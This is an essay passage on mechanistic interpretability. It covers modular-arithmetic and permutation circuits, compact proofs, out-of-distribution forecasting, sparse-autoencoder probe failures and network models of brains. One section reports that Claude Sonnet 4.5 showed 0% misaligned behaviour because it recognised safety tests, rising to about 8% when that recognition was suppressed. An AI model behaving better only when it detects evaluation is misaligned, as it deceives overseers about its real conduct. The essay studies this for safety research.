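Palumbo and colleagues criticise IIA for comparing outputs without directly checking whether the internal states correspond. Their conditions would catch some errors that comparing ordinary outputs misses. Suppose an XOR network's middle layer holds only the two variables of the "not both" formula. The layer then has the same state for (0,1) and (1,0), but the variables of the "one without the other" formula differ between those inputs. That formula therefore violates condition 1 on at least one of the four inputs under any translation.

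If the layer instead holds a and b separately, both formulas can satisfy all four conditions with no errors, each with its own translation. Palumbo and colleagues present the conditions as a minimum that may not always be sufficient. Researchers who use them still need a reason to prefer one translation over another.

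## A case history: networks that do modular arithmetic

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 gives 2, and in general (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Researchers have made unusually detailed studies of small networks that learn this task, partly because they can run the networks on every possible input, which for p = 113 means only 12,769 pairs. Yet they have disagreed for years about how the networks do it, even though every proposed account predicts the networks' answers almost perfectly.

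### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. It soon memorised them, but its accuracy on the other 70% stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data and then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With twelve numbers, each step is 30° and 8 + 6 works as follows:

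1. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, or (−1, 0).
2. It multiplies and adds these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. The cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, which is the point at 60°.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. Here 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8 scores −1.

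The right answer scores only 0.13 higher than the next-best answers, and with 113 numbers on the circle the gap would be about 0.0015. Adding the scores from a second circle, where each step has a different angle, widens the gap. If the second circle has steps of 150°, the answer 2 has a total score of 2 and the next-best answers score 1. The trained network used five such step sizes, or frequencies.

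Several kinds of evidence supported this account. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves, showed that the network's representation of the input numbers made significant use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later layers mainly used five of those six. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Ablating any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, while ablating everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

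The researchers also used their account to track the circuit's formation during training. Their "restricted loss" is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and their "excluded loss" is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. The restricted loss began to fall, and the excluded loss to rise, thousands of steps before accuracy on held-out pairs improved, so the circuit was already forming before that accuracy could reveal it.

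This is much better evidence than held-out accuracy, and it left little doubt that the network used these frequencies. It was less decisive about step 2, the operation that combines a with b.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of transformer trained on addition mod 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, so it could only add the two numbers' representations before its next layer. Both reached 100% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues argued that the ordinary network used the algorithm above, which they named the Clock, and that the constant-attention network used a different one, the Pizza.

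The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is at 210°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it is at 30°, at a distance of 1. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, as are those of all other pairs with this sum, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. For a single circle, the two algorithms give answer c these logits:

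Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every c, so the two formulas choose the same answer unless the factor is zero, which happens when the numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 4 and 10 and 1 and 7 both have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 8. The constant-attention network overcame this problem by using several circles. With one circle it was right on 32.8% of pairs, with three on 91.4%, and with six on all of them.

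Since accuracy could not separate the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues devised two other measurements:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a logit responds to a small change in the representation of a with how it responds to the same change in b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two representations, so the responses should match. The score was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one.
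- **Distance irrelevance** is near 0 if the correct answer's logit depends mostly on a − b, as the Pizza formula implies, and is higher if it doesn't. The scores were 0.17 and 0.85.

The Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits after the researchers isolated a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. So the researchers could use predictions to distinguish the two formulas, but only by predicting logits and not just answers.

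Many networks fitted neither description. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, they found networks that looked like hybrids of the two. By their strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of deeper ones did. Others arranged them in lines or looping curves, which the paper did not explain.

### One algorithm or two?

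*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) challenged the division into Clocks and Pizzas, arguing that both are versions of a single procedure modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10.

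The theorem does not apply directly to a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors other than 1. McCracken and colleagues proposed that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency picks out a set of candidates that are close together on its circle. The correct answer is the candidate that all the frequencies pick out. They proved that the number of random frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with n, the size of the circle. By their formula, when n = 59, four frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score.

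They tested this on networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, almost every neuron's input was close to one wave in a plus one wave in b:

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + φ′).

Here f is the neuron's frequency, and φ and φ′ are the phases, which set where the waves peak. Replacing neurons with fitted waves left accuracy unchanged across a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as predicted. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons using products of waves. Their description is partly compatible with a sum of waves, because they fitted the neurons' outputs, and passing a sum of waves through a neuron's nonlinearity creates products.

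Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the Clock does not arise naturally. They proved that, for neurons of the form above, if each neuron's two phases are equal, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency form a disc, as the midpoints do in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. Neither case produces the Clock. They also examined a Clock network published by Zhong's team and found that two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in one such group, and that the points formed a disc.

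They then trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. The distributions for ordinary and constant attention were very similar, with a statistical distance of about 0.03 between them. Both were at least 0.17 from the distribution for a network type that receives a and b side by side and learns a torus.

But the older measurements still separate the two kinds of attention on average, though individual networks overlap. The paper's table lists the difference in gradient symmetricity as "very strong". Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks contain a term that depends directly on a + b, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. There is good evidence that the Clock, as Zhong's team described it, is wrong about the first layer of these networks, but this evidence doesn't show that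 the type of attention makes no difference.

Whether the networks share one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues claim only that the networks share the general strategy of combining several frequencies, and they allow that different circuits can carry it out. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also treat the disc and the torus as one family, because flattening a torus in the right way produces a disc. But flattening loses information. On a twelve-hour clock, the pairs (4, 10) and (1, 7) are the same point on the disc but different points on the torus. Copying this layer's activations from one run to the other would therefore have no effect in a network with only the disc, but could change the answer in a network with the torus.

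The choice of mathematical tools can also make a mechanism look more unfamiliar than it is. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to need every frequency, which suggested an algorithm very different from the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Multiplication mod 7, for example, becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³ (mod 7), their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network appears to add exponents around a circle.

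### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, combining permutations. A permutation rearranges a set of objects, and doing one permutation after another gives a third. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to combine. Mathematicians call a system like this a group, and combining its elements multiplication. The numbers mod p also form a group under addition.

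Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the angle-adding algorithm to all finite groups using representation theory, which describes group elements as matrices. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, then ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for the product ab. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock's logits are a special case.

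In a network trained on permutations of five objects, two such traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Using only those two lowered the loss by 70%. The matrix entries for ab could also be recovered from the hidden activations. Ablating the most important ones raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons' inputs take only a few distinct values, each shared by a set of permutations called a coset, such as all the permutations that move the object in position 5 to position 1.

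Suppose a neuron tests whether ab, which means b followed by a, moves the object in position 5 to position 1. Permutation b moves that object to some position k, and a moves the object in some position m to position 1, so ab makes the move exactly when k = m. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from a, depending on m. From b it receives the negative of the value that a would give if m were equal to k. The two inputs cancel only if k = m, so if the neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that makes the move. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of positions, are enough to identify the permutation.

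This account made some unusual predictions. Reversing the signs of the inputs from both a and b should not affect accuracy, because values that cancelled before still cancel, but reversing only one should ruin it. Across 128 networks, accuracy was 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. The neurons also use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so each neuron gives no response to mismatches with a negative sum. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should make it respond to all mismatches, and doing so did lower the loss.

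| Finding | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Logits follow the traces | Predicted | Also expected, because the number of cosets that ab and c share follows the traces |
| Ablating the relevant components ruins performance | Predicted | Predicted |
| Neurons' inputs are constant on cosets | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Absolute value works better than ReLU | Not predicted | Predicted |
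| The hidden layer multiplies matrices | Predicted, but Stander and colleagues found no evidence except in the trivial case of 1 × 1 matrices | Not needed |

So the matrix account's success in predicting logits did not favour it over its rival, although that success had looked like strong support. The evidence that distinguished the two came from individual neurons and from interventions whose results did not follow from one of the accounts.

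Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both earlier teams had missed. In the most common case for permutations of five objects, each matrix ρ(a) shuffles five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's input from a is the position of one of these vectors along a fixed direction, so it can take only five values. This is why the inputs are constant on cosets.

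The same formula explains why the matrix account came so close. The output weights add up the contributions of all 25 pairs of vectors, and the result has the form ρ(a)Mρ(b), where M is a fixed matrix. So the layer as a whole produces something much like a matrix product, although each neuron only adds two numbers and applies ReLU. Wu and colleagues call their account a step towards unifying the other two. They tested all three accounts by trying to turn them into proofs.

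### Turning an interpretation into a proof

The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). An investigator uses an interpretation to write a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. The program must be valid for any weights, so if the interpretation is wrong, the bound is still true but will usually be low. Running the network on every input always gives a perfect bound without requiring any understanding, so the investigator judges an interpretation both by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and by how short the proof is, measured by how much computation it takes.

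Wu and colleagues use an interpretation to reduce the computation their proof needs. They first build an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly. In that network, the right answer's logit exceeds the next highest by the same margin for every pair of permutations, so one calculation covers all 14,400 pairs. They then bound how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. If the margin is 10 and no logit differs by more than 4, the right answer's logit must still be the highest by at least 2. If logits could differ by 6, the proof could not guarantee the right answer, even if the typical difference were 0.1.

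Gross and colleagues developed the method on transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their interpretation was that the network pays much more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. They trained 151 networks and wrote 102 versions of the proof, including these:

| Proof | Average accuracy bound | Approximate number of operations |
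|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use the network's division into separate pathways | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the interpretation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, with cruder limits on the errors | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more because they must assume that the unexplained parts of the network combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks, where small errors would build up over many components.

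For permutations of five objects, Wu and colleagues' proof ran three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks. They could not get a useful bound from either earlier account alone. That favours their account, but not conclusively, because someone else might find a better way to turn the earlier accounts into proofs. The guarantee was lower for the other 55% of networks, which could mean either that the interpretation is incomplete or that the proof is too pessimistic. The last two rows of the table show how much that pessimism can matter. Wu and colleagues also mention that Yip and others bounded the error of modular-addition networks by treating the neurons as approximating an integral.

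*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any causal explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. A held-out score does not measure how much an explanation simplifies the network's internals. The statement "this network outputs the largest number" predicts the outputs of Gross's networks 99.9% of the time, but it doesn't help anyone construct a proof, because it doesn't mention the weights. A compact proof also covers every input in the stated range, so there is no sampling error. It guarantees only accuracy on the task within that range, not how the network behaves on other inputs or when someone intervenes on it.

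A compact proof also doesn't single out one mechanism. It establishes that the weights have the properties it relies on, but a different interpretation might rely on other properties and give an equally good bound. If one interpretation gives a shorter proof and another gives a tighter bound, there is no obvious way to choose between them. The method is also of little use for very small networks. Checking the four inputs of an XOR network proves its accuracy exactly and takes almost no computation, so no interpretation can shorten the proof by much, and the 45,543 candidates remain tied.

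## Forecasting behaviour in new conditions

A compact proof covers a stated range of inputs, but people also use networks on inputs that nobody has studied. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in use. That requires interpretations that stay accurate out of distribution. The study found some encouraging signs, which it called very preliminary, such as an autoencoder trained only on activations from text that also worked on activations from images. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge.

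### From a known mechanism to a forecast

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a mechanism found on ordinary prompts can predict when a model will answer unusual ones wrongly. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model five tasks:

- the indirect-object task
- PriceTag, which asks whether a price lies between two bounds
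- RAVEL, which tests factual recall
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects
- UnlearnHP, a test of following instructions.

For each task, the prompts were changed in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typos or using a different currency. Only changes that made the model less accurate were used. Rephrasing the indirect-object prompts, for example, lowered its accuracy from 98% to 71%.

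The researchers took algorithms proposed in earlier work and mostly used distributed alignment search to locate their variables in the model's activations. They then used two methods to forecast whether each answer was correct.

The first, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed a key variable in a form that it can use. In the indirect-object task, this variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name:

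1. Run the model on the new prompt, note which name it chooses, and copy the activations that hold the variable.
2. Insert them into a run on a familiar prompt with different names.
3. Check whether the model now chooses the name in the same position as before.
4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts. The more often it works, the more likely the answer to the new prompt is to be correct.

The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to predict the variable's value from the same activations. If the classifier's confidence is low on a new prompt, the method forecasts that the model's answer is probably wrong.

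They compared these methods with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the score on ordinary prompts, then the score after one of the two changes. For methods with several versions, it gives the best score in each condition.

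| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Indirect object, new language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| RAVEL, new examples in the prompt | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
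| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing usually did worse than the other methods based on the mechanism. On ordinary prompts, the last-token probe beat counterfactual simulation on PriceTag, MMLU and UnlearnHP, so someone choosing between the two with an in-distribution test would have picked the one that did worse after these changes.

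It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from using the right activations. The researchers also trained correctness probes on the causal variables and on "background" activations outside the mechanism. Averaged over the tasks, the probes on causal variables scored 0.90 on ordinary prompts and 0.78 on changed ones, while the background probes scored 0.73 and 0.68. The probes on causal variables did better in both conditions but lost more accuracy when the prompts changed. Counterfactual simulation probably does better partly because it checks on each new prompt whether the variable still works as expected.

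Passing an intervention test didn't guarantee good forecasts either. Activations with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally gave better forecasts, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some early activations had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

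### Arguing back from the forecast

This study showed that mechanisms other researchers had already tested were useful for prediction. The reverse inference, from a good forecast to a mechanism, also requires knowing how often a wrong account would forecast well.

Passing a forecasting test is weaker evidence for an interpretation if wrong interpretations often pass too. Suppose one candidate interpretation in five is right, and right ones pass 80% of the time. If wrong ones pass 40% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a candidate is right from 20% to only 33%. If wrong ones pass 4% of the time, a pass raises it to 83%. Nobody knows the real rate for wrong interpretations, but methods that use no mechanism can also forecast well. When Huang and colleagues changed the language of the RAVEL prompts, forecasts based on the model's confidence scored 0.91, compared with 0.94 for counterfactual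 simulation, which does use a mechanism.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a case where the obvious inference from forecast to mechanism is wrong. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid, using training data that fit two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, it is valid if its parentheses are properly nested. The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training, but on strings that satisfy only the counting rule, some networks followed that rule and others followed the nesting rule.

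A third group of networks classified unfamiliar strings only by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They couldn't have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. The researchers suspect that the shortcut survives from early in training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs. An interpretation could therefore predict these networks' outputs perfectly on ordinary strings and still miss the rule they use on unfamiliar ones.

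The researchers then used attention patterns on ordinary strings to predict which rule a network would follow on new ones. In some networks, an attention head distinguished positions where the string up to that point had more closing parentheses than opening ones, which never happens in a properly nested string. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

When the researchers ablated these heads, they found that some types suppressed the nesting rule rather than carrying it out. In a second experiment, with 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted the rule, but ablation did not change the networks' behaviour on new sentences.

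A head can help predict whether a network uses a rule without helping to carry out that rule. A network that tracks nesting at all may be more likely to use the nesting rule, whatever this particular head contributes. Li and colleagues accept this and call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that they value an interpretation for its predictions, whether or not it describes a real mechanism. But their evidence comes from comparing many similar networks, so the forecast might fail for a network trained differently.

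The results of interventions may also fail to carry over to new conditions. In the same study, the effect of ablating a head on ordinary strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones. An investigator could therefore correctly identify what a component does in familiar conditions and still be wrong about its role in others.

### Probes that fail under shift

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that probes using sparse autoencoder features often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on eight datasets and then changed the test prompts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Autoencoder features had seemed promising for robust forecasts because, if features represent concepts, a probe that uses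 a few relevant ones should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones. It did not respond to the French translation at all. The description was accurate for the English test text but too broad, and more English test cases could not have revealed the mistake.

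They also tried removing features that seemed irrelevant. Reducing a probe from eight features to the most relevant one raised its AUC on changed prompts by 0.024 in the living-room task and 0.052 in another, small gains compared with the losses caused by changing the prompts. In French, a feature described as concerning laboratory equipment had an AUC of 0.65, slightly better than the living-room feature. So the main problem was apparently that the relevant features themselves did not generalise.

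Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a more practical task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on other jailbreaks and datasets. A probe using about 20 autoencoder features did well on held-out prompts from the training distribution but clearly worse on the other jailbreaks and datasets. A linear probe using all the activations was nearly perfect on both sets of data.

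The comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because the team had used autoencoder features to find and remove misleading formatting differences in the training data. Even so, the linear probe's success shows that a forecast can be reliable even when the mechanism is unknown. Smith and colleagues say the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, and the probe may be combining many other concepts.

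In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested on several datasets whether probes could detect that a question was answerable. On new datasets, the accuracy of autoencoder features ranged from near chance to better than that of ordinary probes. This inconsistency makes it risky to choose a method by its in-distribution score or by how interpretable it looks.

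### Judging interpretability by its uses

Results like these contributed to a change of strategy at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They argue that researchers should judge their methods by success on "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems that track progress towards a "North Star". A North Star is a larger goal that would help advanced AI turn out well. They consider a proxy good if succeeding at it should make researchers believe they have made progress towards the larger goal.

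Their main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, with only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

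Google DeepMind contrasts this with its own work on sparse autoencoders. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and improved measures such as how accurately they reconstructed activations, but could not tell how better scores related to usefulness. Testing the autoencoders as probes was more informative because the results contradicted the team's prediction that they would generalise better. The team acknowledges one counterexample where autoencoder features seemed better at detecting personal information, though not on English-only data.

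The pragmatic position still allows researchers to pursue understanding. A proxy task can involve finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, or predicting the effect of an intervention. The team doesn't rule out complete reverse-engineering, but considers it far out of reach and wants to judge it by the same practical standard.

### What a proxy has to rule out

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy carries over to the real goal only if it rules out explanations of the network's internals that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. This makes the pragmatic position depend on identifiability, which it seemed to avoid. They think autoencoder probes fail under distribution shift because the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

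Google DeepMind gives the example of a bad lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It can get a perfect score on a benchmark where every lie comes with such a thought, and so can a detector that responds to deception itself. Adding similar cases won't distinguish the two detectors, but a lie without such a thought will. The team already recommends looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, including by testing on other distributions, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

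The reply is right about what a successful proxy must exclude, but identifying the whole mechanism is often unnecessary. If every remaining explanation gives the same forecasts in the conditions that matter, it is safe not to choose between them. A lack of identifiability alone also doesn't predict which method will fail. Smith's linear probe had no identifiability guarantee either, but it generalised almost perfectly.

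The Sonnet result is harder to interpret. Treating 8% as the model's rate of misaligned behaviour when it does not suspect a test assumes that subtracting the direction changed only its recognition of tests. The direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, and removing it could then have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but recognises that researchers need to check for it.

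### When a forecast is enough

If people can collect and label cases from the new conditions, they can measure a forecast's accuracy there without knowing the mechanism. By the earlier sampling bound, a forecast that is right on all 300 of 300 independent cases has an error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. This is enough for many monitoring tasks, as long as someone keeps checking new samples. A forecast can also help people decide which answers to check first, as Huang and colleagues suggest for benchmark builders.

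The bound is much less useful when conditions keep changing, the failures that matter are very rare, or an attacker chooses the inputs. In these cases, a correct account of the mechanism can show where to expect failures. Anyone who knew that the living-room feature responded only to certain English words could have predicted its failure in French without a French test set. But the account must remain true in the new conditions, as the parentheses networks show. Counterfactual simulation has the advantage of checking this for each input, although it requires a good account of the task.

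People who want to change a network need causal evidence. Someone who strengthened the attention heads that predicted the nesting rule could end up suppressing it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the knowledge required depends on the task:

- For a yes-or-no classification, it is enough to know the features up to an invertible linear map, because a linear probe can still separate the classes.
- Steering a model towards a concept requires separating the group of dimensions that represents it from those for other concepts.
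- Editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying individual features.

These are proposed minimum requirements, and the researchers leave open how little is enough in practice. Even steering may not require knowing the complete mechanism if the only aim is to change behaviour in conditions where someone can measure the result.

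## Treating a network's internals as the mechanism of the world

Scientists train networks to predict brain activity, human choices and other natural processes, and some hope to learn how those processes work by studying the networks. This hope rests on the assumption that a network that predicts a system well contains the system's mechanism. The assumption is hard to check for a real brain, because nobody knows the brain's mechanism well enough to compare it with a network's. Researchers have therefore tested the assumption on artificial systems whose mechanisms they know.

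### A simulated fish

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated larval zebrafish that swims to follow moving stripes. Its circuit has 36 neural units in three groups. Eight units receive signals from the eyes and hold them for a while, 24 combine the signals from both eyes and have no memory of their own, and four control swimming and turning.

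The task was to predict the activity of every unit, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the next 256 milliseconds. The fish saw four patterns of stripes: outward motion in both eyes, inward motion in both eyes, and two with opposite motion in each eye. The researchers built and tested models on three patterns, using the last 20% of the data for the ordinary held-out test. They kept back the fourth pattern to test the models on a new stimulus.

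They first scored the true circuit as if it were a candidate model. Its only errors came from rounding when it received the visual input, but without that input it did worse than a baseline that repeats each unit's last value, because the circuit's activity fades when nothing drives it. A resting unit in the first group moves 1% of the way towards its input at each step, so with no input it keeps 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, of its activity after 256 steps. In the simulation, the stripes kept moving and the activity did not fade, so the baseline predicted it better. A test that leaves out an important input can therefore rank the true mechanism below a rule with no mechanism.

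The researchers then supplied the visual input and had a language model write and revise up to 500 prediction programs, guided by the programs' accuracy on the three familiar patterns. On the ordinary test, the best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods, but on the new pattern its error was about 2,800 times higher than on the ordinary test.

A second search also received information about the circuit's wiring. The researchers compared the winners of both searches with the true circuit using two measures. Connectivity error is the difference between a model and the true circuit in how a small change in each unit's current activity affects each unit's next activity. Impulse-response error is the difference in how activity dies away after one or all of the units are switched on.

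| | Best model without wiring diagram | Best model with wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Impulse-response error, resting | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Impulse-response error, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Constraining the model with the wiring diagram reduced connectivity error more than 30-fold and impulse-response error more than 5-fold. The unconstrained model had largely missed the connections from the first group to the second. It predicted the second group from that group's own past activity, although those units have no memory. This works on familiar patterns because activity changes little from one millisecond to the next. The winning program has this shortcut built in, since it computes each unit's new value by adjusting the old one.

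The ordinary test ranked the two models correctly, but their scores differed by only 0.00004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise in real recordings could easily hide a difference that small.

Lueckmann and colleagues recommend accuracy on new stimuli as the main measure of a model. This is a good way to reject models, but their figures suggest it is a weaker way to confirm them. Among the 50 best unconstrained models, the middle half of errors on the new pattern ranged from 0.006 to 0.023, nearly a fourfold difference, while the middle half of connectivity errors ranged only from 7.55 to 7.73. Models that had much lower errors on the new pattern could therefore still have the wrong wiring.

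### What the wiring diagram gave away

The second search started with a large part of the answer. Its instructions gave the three groups, the order in which they influence one another, and the visual input that matches each unit in the first group. They also specified which of the 192 possible connections from the first group to the second exist, and that the second group does not depend on its own past. This last hint ruled out the unconstrained model's main mistake, so some of the 30-fold improvement was guaranteed.

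The search still had to find the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits, and the best model closely matched the true pattern of both. This is good evidence that a wiring diagram and activity data together can reveal a mechanism that activity data alone did not. It is less certain that this would work in a real fish, because the simulation had no unobserved units and very little noise.

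### Known networks in place of brains

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well their activations predict recordings from an animal's brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found in *System Identification of Neural Systems* that very different networks got nearly the same score on recordings from most areas of the macaque visual cortex. Either the networks were equally good models of the brain, or some were better and the score did not reflect it.

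To find out, they replaced the brain with an artificial network of known design, the target. They fitted a linear map from each candidate network's activations to each unit of the target, and measured how well it predicted the unit's response to held-out images. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually with different weights from a separate training run. There was no noise, so the test was much easier than one on a real brain.

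The target's own architecture usually scored highest, but for several layers in three of the target networks, a different one scored higher. ResNet18 passes activity only forward, yet the best match for some of its layers was CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. A neuroscientist relying on these scores would have concluded that ResNet18 had feedback connections too.

A second measure compares how two networks represent whole sets of images. The right architecture scored highest on it for every target tested, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high. Natural images separated the candidates better than textures and noise, and measuring more units also helped. But when the target is a brain, the candidates will rarely include its exact architecture, so the researchers also tested whether the scores could identify the general type of network, using 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers.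 The scores of the two types overlapped in most layers.

AlexNet, an early image classifier, predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted a separately trained copy of AlexNet. Brain scores may therefore already be close to the highest that this method would give even a correct architecture. Han and colleagues suggest designing images that particular architectures should respond to differently, and checking the brain's anatomy independently.

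### Orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them accurately without knowing what force produced them. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

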